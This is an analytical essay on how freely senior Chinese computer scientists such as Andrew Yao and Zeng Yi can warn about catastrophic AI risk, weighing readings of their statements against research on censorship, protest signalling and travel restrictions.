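# How freely Chinese scientists can speak about catastrophic AI risk

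## The scientists, their warnings and the institutions they work in

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Western scientists made the idea famous, but since about 2020 several of China's most senior computer scientists have also raised it at conferences in Beijing and Shanghai, in Chinese journals and in texts written with foreign colleagues. China is a one-party state that controls the press and supervises the universities and laboratories where these scientists work, so outsiders disagree about how to interpret their statements. Some think the scientists are speaking their minds, while others think the authorities are merely tolerating a debate or are using professors to address foreigners.

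### The speakers

The best known of them is Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He returned to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua and set up the "Yao Class", a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). In July 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

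Yao also speaks about subjects other than AI's dangers, so his alarming quotations alone give a misleading picture of him. At the same conference in July 2026, he lectured on the limits of AI, arguing that however much data it has, it remains a Turing machine and cannot solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. 胡 (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, reports that most of the talk was about AI in science and its future combination with quantum computing. A day earlier, 王 (2026), in *知名院士，发出警醒*, had covered another Yao appearance under a headline that means roughly "Renowned academician sounds a wake-up call". The call was for universities and researchers to adapt quickly to AI, so a count of warnings based on headlines would wrongly include it.

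Zeng Yi is blunter and more consistent. On 4 July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction "has always existed", and that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically safe. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his remarks in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He had said nearly the same thing to the United Nations Security Council in July 2023, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk. For years Zeng was a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. By July 2026 he held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing and was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

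Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. With Yao and a group of Western scientists, he co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Loss of control here means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. When Xue speaks for himself, he tends to talk about institutions. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, for example, he complained that existing international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

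*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021) is the earliest detailed Chinese treatment of the danger, and Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun are among its seven authors. In 2024 Sheehan described Gao as a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory. Huang is a professor at the same university and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It traces the risk to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that nobody can control. It proposes assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Sheehan quotes its starkest warning, that if an AGI improved itself repeatedly until it far outstripped human minds, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic"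 unless people had prepared sufficient countermeasures. Gao has since sounded calmer, describing AGI as a distant possibility at the 2024 conference where Yao spoke of elimination.

Huang's views are harder to pin down. The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces them back to a 2015 essay in which he mostly welcomed a coming "superbrain" but admitted that people might meet "angels or devils". Later he said that the scary thing about AI was that "it learns pretty much everything under the sun", and thousands of times faster than people do. By 2025 his advice was to build stronger shields and leave the spear sharp, meaning that safety work should speed up but AI development need not slow down. Logogram also notes that the Beijing Academy has published rather little safety research, given its chairman's statements about the risks.

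Zhou Bowen's actions match his words more closely. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory after a career at IBM and the online retailer JD.com, and he complains that work on safety lags far behind work on capability. His proposed remedy, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It is more a slogan than a law, and Logogram finds the technical framework behind it thin in places, but the laboratory produces some of the best Chinese research on dangerous capabilities.

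Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院). With Yao and two foreign scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. His clearest warning is the collective statement from the group's London meeting of April 2026, which his institute published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement deals mostly with cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Near the end, it lists loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems among future risks.

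### Professors who advise the state

Nearly all of these people hold more than one position, and the second is often with the state. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Zeng belongs to a national committee on AI governance. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, written before he moved to Renmin University, also lists him in expert groups of the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Huang and Zhou lead laboratories that IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes as government-backed. Yao, Xue, Zhou and Zeng all appear among the leaders of China's AI safety association, founded in 2025.

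Gao has come closest to China's top leaders. In 2018 he briefed the Politburo, the small group of leaders who run the Communist Party, at its only study session devoted entirely to AI, as Sheehan told Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. Even the 2021 paper was partly advice to the state. Its funding came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on how China should keep new AI secure and under its own control. The funding doesn't show that officials asked for the word "catastrophic", but the paper was written within the advisory system, for readers who had commissioned a study.

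Academics have more influence over AI policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. Sheehan writes that Chinese business leaders are less willing to argue in public and less able to shape the debate, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them as policy develops. Professors from Tsinghua and Peking University, for instance, advised on the country's AI regulations. Singer and colleagues call academics main channels for policy ideas and say they often advise senior Party leaders. The two groups overlap, since Zhang and Zhou both came from industry, but they make their warnings from research institutions.

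Sheehan considers Yao one of the computer scientists whom officials listen to most, but he told Colville that outsiders have to infer whether Yao's warnings reach the leadership, because the evidence is circumstantial. President Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024 to mark his twenty years of work in China, but the letter was about his teaching and research and did not mention extinction.

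### The party-state and its media

The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government, courts, universities and media that it directs. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. The state supervises all the institutions that make up the AI safety association, and some of them are under ministries, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*.

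Several agencies have a hand in AI, with overlapping powers that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* treats as an obstacle to diplomacy in its own right. Three of them matter most to what scientists can say:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the Party's main internet regulator. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and its chief worry has been what people read and see. When Sheehan spoke to developers in 2024 they described constant testing of their models, with the limits on acceptable content shifting by the day or week.
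- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs research policy. Before ChatGPT it was the only part of the government to refer explicitly to loss of human control over AI, through the norms that Xue's committee drafted.
- The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, which gives it an interest in scientists' foreign contacts. Its minister published an essay in September 2026 on six principal risks from AI, among them a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports.

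A professor's warning about runaway machines may therefore land on the desk of an official whose first concern is rumour, or espionage.

Official media belong to the Party or the state, and they differ in how closely they speak for the leadership. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, *Qiushi* is the Committee's theory journal, and *China Daily* is a state newspaper in English for foreign readers. Even an article in a high-ranking outlet can be read in more than one way. When *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, noted that some might take the piece as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. Commercial outlets, such as the portals Sina and Tencent News, belong to companies and depend on traffic. They do not speak for the leadership, but the Cyberspace Administration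 regularly tells the big platforms how to cover events that worry it. Commercial portals also carry reports from official media. The "wake-up call" report on Yao, for example, came from *China News Weekly*, a magazine of a state news agency, and reached readers through Tencent.

### Anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a call for AI *anquan* may concern accidents, hostile attacks or the stability of Party rule. Sheehan translates ambiguous cases as "safety/security". The 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues, for example, has "security risks" in its official English title, although much of the abstract is about machines that escape human control, which an English-speaking researcher would call a safety problem. The project that funded the paper used *anquan* next to a stock phrase for technology that China controls without depending on foreigners.

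For years, officials who spoke of AI *anquan* mostly meant ideology, political stability and online content. Sheehan told Colville that this had begun to change by 2024, and that some official uses had moved closer to the Western sense of catastrophic risk. His best example is a Party decision of July 2024, which called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and dangerous pathogens. This placement suggests that the word refers to large accidents, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. But an official explainer published with the decision named jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" and did not mention loss of control over AI, so context does not always settle which meaning is intended.

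The ambiguity of *anquan* is useful to a speaker. When a scientist asks for more attention to it, a foreign colleague will hear concern about rogue systems, while a censor will hear support for orderly content. But the ambiguity cannot explain away everything the seven have said, because "eliminated" and "extinction" have no second, politically convenient meaning.

### One speech, three readings

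The facts of Yao's 2024 speech fit more than one interpretation. He told a prominent public meeting in Shanghai that humanity might be eliminated, at a time when China's leaders badly wanted to catch up with the United States in AI, which looks like courage. But he was also China's most respected computer scientist, had just been praised by the president, and was speaking on a question where the Party had not yet taken a firm position, so the speech also looks like permitted debate. Sheehan, who sat on a panel there, said the organisers wanted to attract foreigners and show them a China that was open and responsible with AI. On that account, Yao's warning helped present that image, whatever he intended.

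Specialists are similarly divided. MIRI lists quotations from Yao, Zeng and Xue alongside others from Xi, the premier and a Chinese ambassador as signs of a shared willingness to cooperate. Singer and colleagues think the experts appear genuinely concerned, but that the government probably backs their association mainly to gain a place in international talks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether that association reflects a national commitment or "is mostly talk", and finds little substantive action so far. Logogram thinks it unlikely that the warnings are chiefly a show for foreigners, but suspects that some experts want to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists, which they could want without any encouragement from the state.

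Anyone judging whether Chinese and foreign scientists share a concern about AI can trust Chinese scientists' warnings too little or too much. During the Cold War the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, and Sheehan argues that a similar exchange over AI would first require both sides to recognise a common threat. A foreign scientist who dismisses sincere warnings as propaganda loses a possible partner in that work. One who mistakes official messaging for private conviction may expect restraint that never comes, since Beijing has lately issued warnings about AI while rejecting American calls to slow its development. What Yao believes, what the state lets him say and what it gains from his saying it are separate questions, because he could sincerely believe what he says in a speech that also suits the people who invited him.

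## Independent view, tolerated dissent or state signal: what each would look like

Each of the usual interpretations of a Chinese scientist's warning answers one question about it and leaves the others open.

- An independent view is a warning that the speaker holds for their own reasons and would give whatever the official line, meaning the position that Party documents, leaders' speeches and ministry statements take at a given time. This is a claim about where the warning came from.
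- Tolerated dissent is a warning that departs from the official line and that the state could punish but does not. This is a claim about what the state permits.
- State-sanctioned signalling is a warning that the state prompts, approves or promotes to tell an audience something useful to it. This is a claim about who uses the warning.

The same speech can be an independent view, tolerated dissent and a state signal. Suppose a professor concludes from her own research that people may lose control of advanced AI, and says so at a conference in Shanghai when the official line is that AI is safe in Chinese hands. Officials see her text in advance and allow it, and a diplomat later quotes it abroad as proof that China takes the danger seriously. The diplomat's use of her warning does not show that she was insincere.

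The definitions are also hard to apply. Whether a view is independent depends on what the speaker would have said under a different official line, which nobody can observe until the line changes. Dissent requires an official line to depart from, and there may not have been one when Yao gave his 2024 speech. Toleration implies that an official noticed the warning and decided to leave it alone, but perhaps nobody in authority was paying attention. Signalling covers everything from the state drafting a speech to the state reprinting it a week later, and the scientist may have had no part in the reprinting.

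### The courtesy reading

Some sceptics propose a fourth reading, in which the warnings are a courtesy to foreign colleagues. Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer in China, made this case in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. The post was a response to Western readers who were encouraged by a new Chinese guideline on AI. Lao Mein argues that Chinese scientists are used to dealing with Western counterparts and have learned which words get a paper published, such as "diversity" and "no conflict of interest". A sentence about AI risk in a paper from Peking University might serve the same purpose. Lao Mein had also looked through the Chinese forums on AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, posting in English, and knew of only one group in the country doing technical work on the problem, which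 its founder was funding entirely himself.

One reader fairly objected that the post offered almost no evidence, for instance from Chinese newspapers. Lao Mein's later comments also soften the claim by reporting that colleagues did not deny the risk when it came up. They found it interesting, said they might change jobs if somebody paid well for work on it, and went back to what they were doing.

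There is some better evidence that the wider public worries little about catastrophic AI risk. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find the doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. But senior computer scientists could well be more worried than students or the general public. Courtesy to foreign hosts also doesn't easily explain the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues, which they wrote in Chinese as part of a domestic consulting project. It better explains a line in a joint communiqué, where a Chinese signatory may be accepting wording that matters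 more to the other side.

### What each reading predicts

The four readings lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe:

| | Independent view | Tolerated dissent | State-sanctioned signalling | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows the speaker's own work and technical events; may come before any official interest | Comes when officials are enforcing the line loosely | Clusters around summits, negotiations and diplomatic launches | Clusters around joint meetings and papers with foreign co-authors |
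| Chinese and English audiences | Same substance for both | Same substance, with more careful wording in Chinese | Strongest for whichever audience the state wants to reach | Strong in English, faint or missing in Chinese |
| When the official line turns | Continues | Continues until officials lose patience, then stops | Changes with the line | Changes little while foreign contacts last |
| Disagreement among scientists | Open, lasting and about substance | Open, but inside limits that few people test | Little; similar phrases from several speakers | Little, because few people care enough to argue |
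| Media coverage | Patchy, depending on editors | Some, including in state papers, but no campaign | Prominent and repeated, often in English as well | Slight at home |

Timing gives some support to the independent reading. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before China had an AI safety association to show to foreigners, so the state probably didn't invent the concern for diplomatic use. This history is much weaker evidence of why a particular scientist spoke in a particular month.

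A change in the official line should be the most revealing test, because a scientist who spoke only for the state would change position with it. The line appeared to change in September 2026, when China dismissed a week of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, explains that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Beijing was rejecting a slowdown and the motives of the people asking for one, so a professor could keep warning about loss of control without contradicting it. Only a scientist who publicly backed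 the slowdown would have been taking a clear risk.

Silence after a change in the official line is also hard to interpret. Someone with a sincere view may stop talking out of fear, while a spokesman may stop because his instructions have changed, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Under the strict definition, a person who falls silent no longer counts as giving an independent view, but this does not show that they never held one.

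Chinese scientists do disagree in public about AI. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complaining that people exaggerate isolated successes and generalise from them, which leads to overpromising. Yao, by contrast, talks of a new species far more powerful than humans. This contrast is evidence against the idea that one office dictates what every scientist says. The evidence is weaker than it might be, though, because Mei's doubts may also suit the authorities. The same article reports that officials wanted to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in AI, and a respected sceptic helps them do that.

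### What Chinese censors remove

Tolerated dissent is a plausible reading only if the Chinese authorities allow some criticism. The best-known evidence that they do comes from social media. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall.

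The researchers tested whether censors were removing criticism of the state or anything to do with collective action, meaning people organising outside government control, whether a post was critical or not. They traced 87 sudden bursts of posting to specific events, then compared the share of posts that censors removed during a burst with the share they removed at other times. For events with the potential for collective action, such as protests, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news.

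Next they sorted the posts by attitude to the government. On protests in Inner Mongolia, a bombing in Fuzhou and the arrest of Ai Weiwei, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, including those that took the government's side. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10 per cent, whether or not a post was hostile. A post accusing the Party of breaking its promise of constitutional government stayed up. Censors cracked down on talk of a run on salt in Zhejiang province, where a false rumour had spread that iodised salt protected people from Fukushima's radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it was prompting crowds to act. The two exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at a high rate all the time.

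That study could not include posts that automatic filters had held back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. The posts varied in whether they concerned a collective-action event and whether they supported the government, and the researchers assigned them to accounts at random. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, while attacking the government instead of praising it had no clear effect. The team also set up a website and asked their software suppliers how to censor it. They found considerable uncertainty about what the government required, and suggested that this could itself be a means of control, because it is easier to keep people away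 from a vague limit than from a clear one.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study appeared during official consultations, when the state was asking the public to criticise its proposals. Counting invited and uninvited criticism together makes censors look more tolerant than they are. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews studies which found that censors also remove challenges to the Party's primacy that are unrelated to organising. Censors are more tolerant of complaints that the government is doing its job badly.

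On this evidence, a lecture about human extinction should be fairly safe, because it doesn't attack any leader, challenge the Party's primacy or call for protests. Censors would leave it online whether the speaker was sincere, merely tolerated or following state instructions, so its staying online is almost no help in telling these readings apart. The theory would be more informative about a scientist who called for demonstrations outside AI laboratories, but none of the well-known Chinese warnings does that.

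These results may not carry over to scientists today. Members of the public wrote the 2011 posts, the researchers' team wrote the 2013 posts, and both studies measured only whether censors removed or blocked a post. King and colleagues acknowledge that they missed self-censorship, threats and arrests, and they expected that the government cared most about the discussions they could not observe. A professor could also lose a laboratory, an appointment or permission to travel, and a count of deleted posts would not capture those penalties.

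A scientist's prominence also affects how the state treats what they say. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied leaked censorship documents from a social media company that reported some of its users to the government. They found that control often depended more on who was posting than on what the post said, and that the Party tries to co-opt, repress or limit influential people outside its ranks. By that logic, Yao or Zeng should attract more scrutiny than an ordinary blogger who says the same thing. But the leading scientists already sit on official committees and run state-supervised institutions, so the Party may see little need to control them further. Gueorguiev and Malesky's objection is especially relevant to these scientists. If a ministry asks an expert panel what could go wrong with AI and a member answers "catastrophe", the state has requested that criticism,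 so it shouldn't be counted as tolerated dissent.

### Permission as a message to foreigners

A government can also communicate with foreigners by deciding which of its citizens to restrain. In the dissertation *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss (2008) draws on a year of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews to examine why China allows some nationalist protests and stops others. The authorities let people demonstrate against the United States in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia during a NATO air strike. They did not allow protests in 2001, after an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet.

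Weiss argues that protests against foreigners endanger the government that permits them. The crowd may turn on its own leaders for being weak, and it becomes harder to disperse as it grows. This has happened in China. Weiss traces links from the anti-Japanese protests of 1985 to the pro-democracy movement that ended in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and two Party general secretaries lost their posts during that period. A government that lets a protest grow is therefore taking a risk, and it also makes giving way more politically damaging at home. Foreign negotiators can see this, and have reason to believe that the government will stand firm.

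Stopping a protest, by contrast, reassures foreigners by showing that the government will give up some political support at home in order to cooperate, according to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's later book. In the 2001 crisis, an aide to the American ambassador noted that students had wanted to demonstrate and that the government had forbidden it. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that China's handling of protest in the two crises affected what American officials believed about its resolve.

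Protests make a government's message credible because they could get out of its control. In 1999, by contrast, Chinese officials feared losing control and managed the demonstrations so visibly that American officials discounted them. Weiss excludes state-organised rallies from the theory because they carry no comparable danger.

The state risks little by letting Yao speak at a conference, because nobody expects his audience to march on a government building. A foreign government should therefore not read much into the permission. Talk of extinction could put people off a technology that the leadership wants them to adopt, or help foreigners who want China to slow down, but those risks are much smaller than the danger of a mob. In Weiss's cases, China also reassured foreigners by silencing people, which hurt its patriotic credentials, whereas with AI it would reassure them by letting people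 talk.

The protests do suggest how a government might best use its professors. If foreigners ignore statements that they can see the state directing, the government would do best to find professors who already hold convenient views and leave them alone. State-sanctioned signalling, done well, would then look almost exactly like an independent view. In The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), Weiss recalled an activist telling her that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose". The activist could resent being used and still protest sincerely.

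Weiss also suggested in that interview that China would be more convincing abroad if it allowed more debate at home. Foreigners are more likely to believe an opinion when the people expressing it feel safe to disagree, and agreement between people who usually disagree is especially persuasive. By that reasoning, Mei Hong's scepticism makes Yao's warning more credible, because it suggests that prominent scientists have some choice about which view to take.

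### The contest to define AI risk

Others besides scientists and states can gain from a warning. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay that *China Daily* published in September 2025, starts with a conference in Shanghai that July. There the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton repeated his warning that AI might surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from many countries appeared to take the warning seriously, but then everyone went back to competing. Dong asks why the need to survive does not unite them if the threat is existential.

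Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. The blast of a nuclear weapon can be measured, and scientists largely agree on the indicators of climate change. There is no such agreement on whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines, so each party can promote the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, which builds on its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Companies and professions also promote definitions that suit them. OpenAI and Anthropic each emphasise the problems that their own research equips them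 to solve, and it is computer scientists who warn of technical catastrophe.

The argument therefore applies to Western warnings as much as Chinese ones. An American laboratory head who says that AI could kill everyone may believe it and also benefit from rules that only large laboratories can meet. Few people would treat the benefit as proof of lying, and the same standard should apply to a professor in Beijing whose warning helps Chinese diplomacy. It should also apply to Dong, whose essay appeared in a state newspaper for foreign readers. The essay recommends several competing systems of governance over a single global agreement, a conclusion that Beijing would not mind. But Dong also lists China among the contestants, which someone writing simple advocacy would probably have left out.

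The essay is less helpful for judging whether any of the warnings is correct, because knowing who gains from a definition of the risk does not establish how likely AI systems are to escape control. Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

### Weighing two pieces of evidence

Most observations fit more than one reading, but they can fit one better than another. Bayes' rule uses that difference to update the probability of each reading. It multiplies the reading's probability before the observation by the likelihood of the observation if that reading were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The numbers below are only illustrative.

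Suppose a scientist's warning is equally likely to be an independent view, tolerated dissent or state-sanctioned signalling, and a state newspaper then prints it. The chance of this might be 0.5 if the warning is an independent view, 0.6 if it is tolerated dissent and 0.9 if it is signalling, because a state that wants people to hear a message will usually print it. Publication would then raise the probability of signalling from one third to 0.45, and lower the probabilities of tolerated dissent and an independent view to 0.30 and 0.25.

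Suppose the same scientist then signs an international call that the Chinese government does not endorse. The chance of that might be 0.4 if the scientist is expressing an independent view, 0.3 if this is tolerated dissent and 0.1 if it is a state signal, since someone speaking for the state would rarely go beyond what it supports. Multiplying by the previous probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing each by their total, 0.235, gives about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. The signature more than reverses the effect of the newspaper article, making a state signal the least likely of the three.

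The result depends heavily on the likelihoods, which are guesses. A government might like a few of its scientists to sign foreign statements it has not endorsed, since this makes them look independent without committing the government to anything. If that raises the chance of a signature under signalling from 0.1 to 0.3, the final figures are about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.42, and signalling is again the most likely explanation. People who agree on every fact about a scientist could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how subtle the Chinese state is.

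The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that under any given reading, one does not make the other more or less likely. This assumption often fails. If three state newspapers carry the same news agency report, a careless analyst might apply the first set of likelihoods three times and raise the probability of signalling from 0.33 to 0.68, although all three articles came from one editorial decision. A signature and an article may also be connected, if the newspaper printed the warning because the signature had made news.

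The most damaging assumption is that exactly one reading is true. A fourth possibility is that the scientist is sincere and the state promotes the warning because it finds the warning useful. A newspaper would then have a 0.9 probability of printing the warning, as under signalling, and the scientist a 0.4 probability of signing the foreign call, as under an independent view. If all four possibilities start at one quarter, the same two observations bring the probability of this combination to about 0.43, compared with 0.24 for an independent view that the state does not promote, 0.22 for tolerated dissent and 0.11 for pure signalling.

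## How the state limits what a scientist can say

A scientist's warning is good evidence of conviction only if the scientist risked something by giving it, for example if signing a foreign statement could mean losing a laboratory. The party-state can put pressure on scientists through appointments, research funding, permission to travel, secrecy law and internet controls. The most detailed evidence about AI researchers concerns travel, and much of it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

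### Posts, Party discipline and grants

At a Chinese public university, a Party committee ranks above the president and decides on senior appointments. Professors who belong to the Party also answer to its discipline inspectors, who can reprimand or expel them. An official who wants a professor to say less can use milder measures than dismissal, such as leaving the professor off the next expert committee or choosing someone else to lead a new institute. Yao, Zeng and the others owe much of their influence to positions like these, and the public might never learn that losing one was a punishment.

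Grants give the state similar leverage. It pays for much academic research and sets the priorities, so a ministry can withhold money from a line of work without forbidding it. But a state consulting project funded at least one warning about catastrophic AI risk, the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues. The idea that officials would use posts or grants against a scientist who warned about AI is inferred from how the institutions work, not from a reported case.

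### Travel and foreign contacts

Immigration authorities, ministries and provincial governments can all stop a citizen from leaving China. For years they mainly restricted executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Since early 2025 the restrictions have spread to private AI companies.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to the Taipei Times's summary of the report (2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. Executives in AI and robotics were to visit America and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Those who went had to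 report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month, and another founder had cancelled an American trip in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai had issued warnings, but that there was no official ban.

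For scientists who work with foreigners on AI safety, the debriefing could matter more than the advice to stay at home. People who expect to tell an official whom they met will probably speak more carefully, even if nobody objects to the meeting. But the *Journal* described the procedure for company executives, and professors may have faced different rules.

In March 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's managers or from the government. It was also unknown how many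 of the company's roughly 130 employees were affected. A firm might restrict travel because it fears losing engineers to rivals, so the case is weaker evidence of state control than the headlines suggest.

Reports from 2026 describe government involvement more explicitly. In March, according to press accounts cited by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, the authorities barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they dealt with its purchase by Meta. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) quoted unnamed people who said that AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed government approval to travel abroad if the authorities considered them strategically important.

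New written rules came later still. In July Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order 841, a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Several of its provisions could affect a scientist:

- Under Article 3, immigration officers may ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check their reasons for a trip, and may refuse exit to anyone who makes false statements. Whoever issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy.
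- Under Article 4, a ministry or provincial government may keep people in China for six months to three years after they return from abroad, if they did something illegal there that endangered national security and interests.
- Article 4 also covers people who break rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that "may endanger" China's industrial or technological security. Ministries may bar them from leaving, and the article sets no maximum period.
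- Under Article 6, the authority normally has to explain an exit ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it. It need not do so where an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

The order is narrower than some headlines suggest. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, stress that it creates no general requirement for approval to leave China. CISTEC thinks the order supplies an explicit legal basis for exit bans like the one in the Manus case. The English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on safety advice for tourists and, on restrictions, mentions only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Chong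 added in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how China used the power only once there were cases.

Two weeks after the order took effect, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives now needed approval for their spouses and children to travel too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, relayed further claims that this was not a total ban, that it might not apply to every restricted person's family, and that Beijing planned to add more people over time. These details again came from unnamed sources.

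The anonymous accounts agree about the direction of policy, and the published order makes them easier to believe. They attribute the restrictions to concerns about technology leaks, loss of talent and arrests abroad. Those concerns apply whether an engineer thinks AI is harmless or expects it to kill everyone, so the restrictions are poor evidence that Beijing wants to suppress warnings. The restrictions also haven't ended contact with foreign safety researchers, since Chinese scientists signed the statement from the London meeting in April 2026, though permission to sign such statements is separate from permission to travel.

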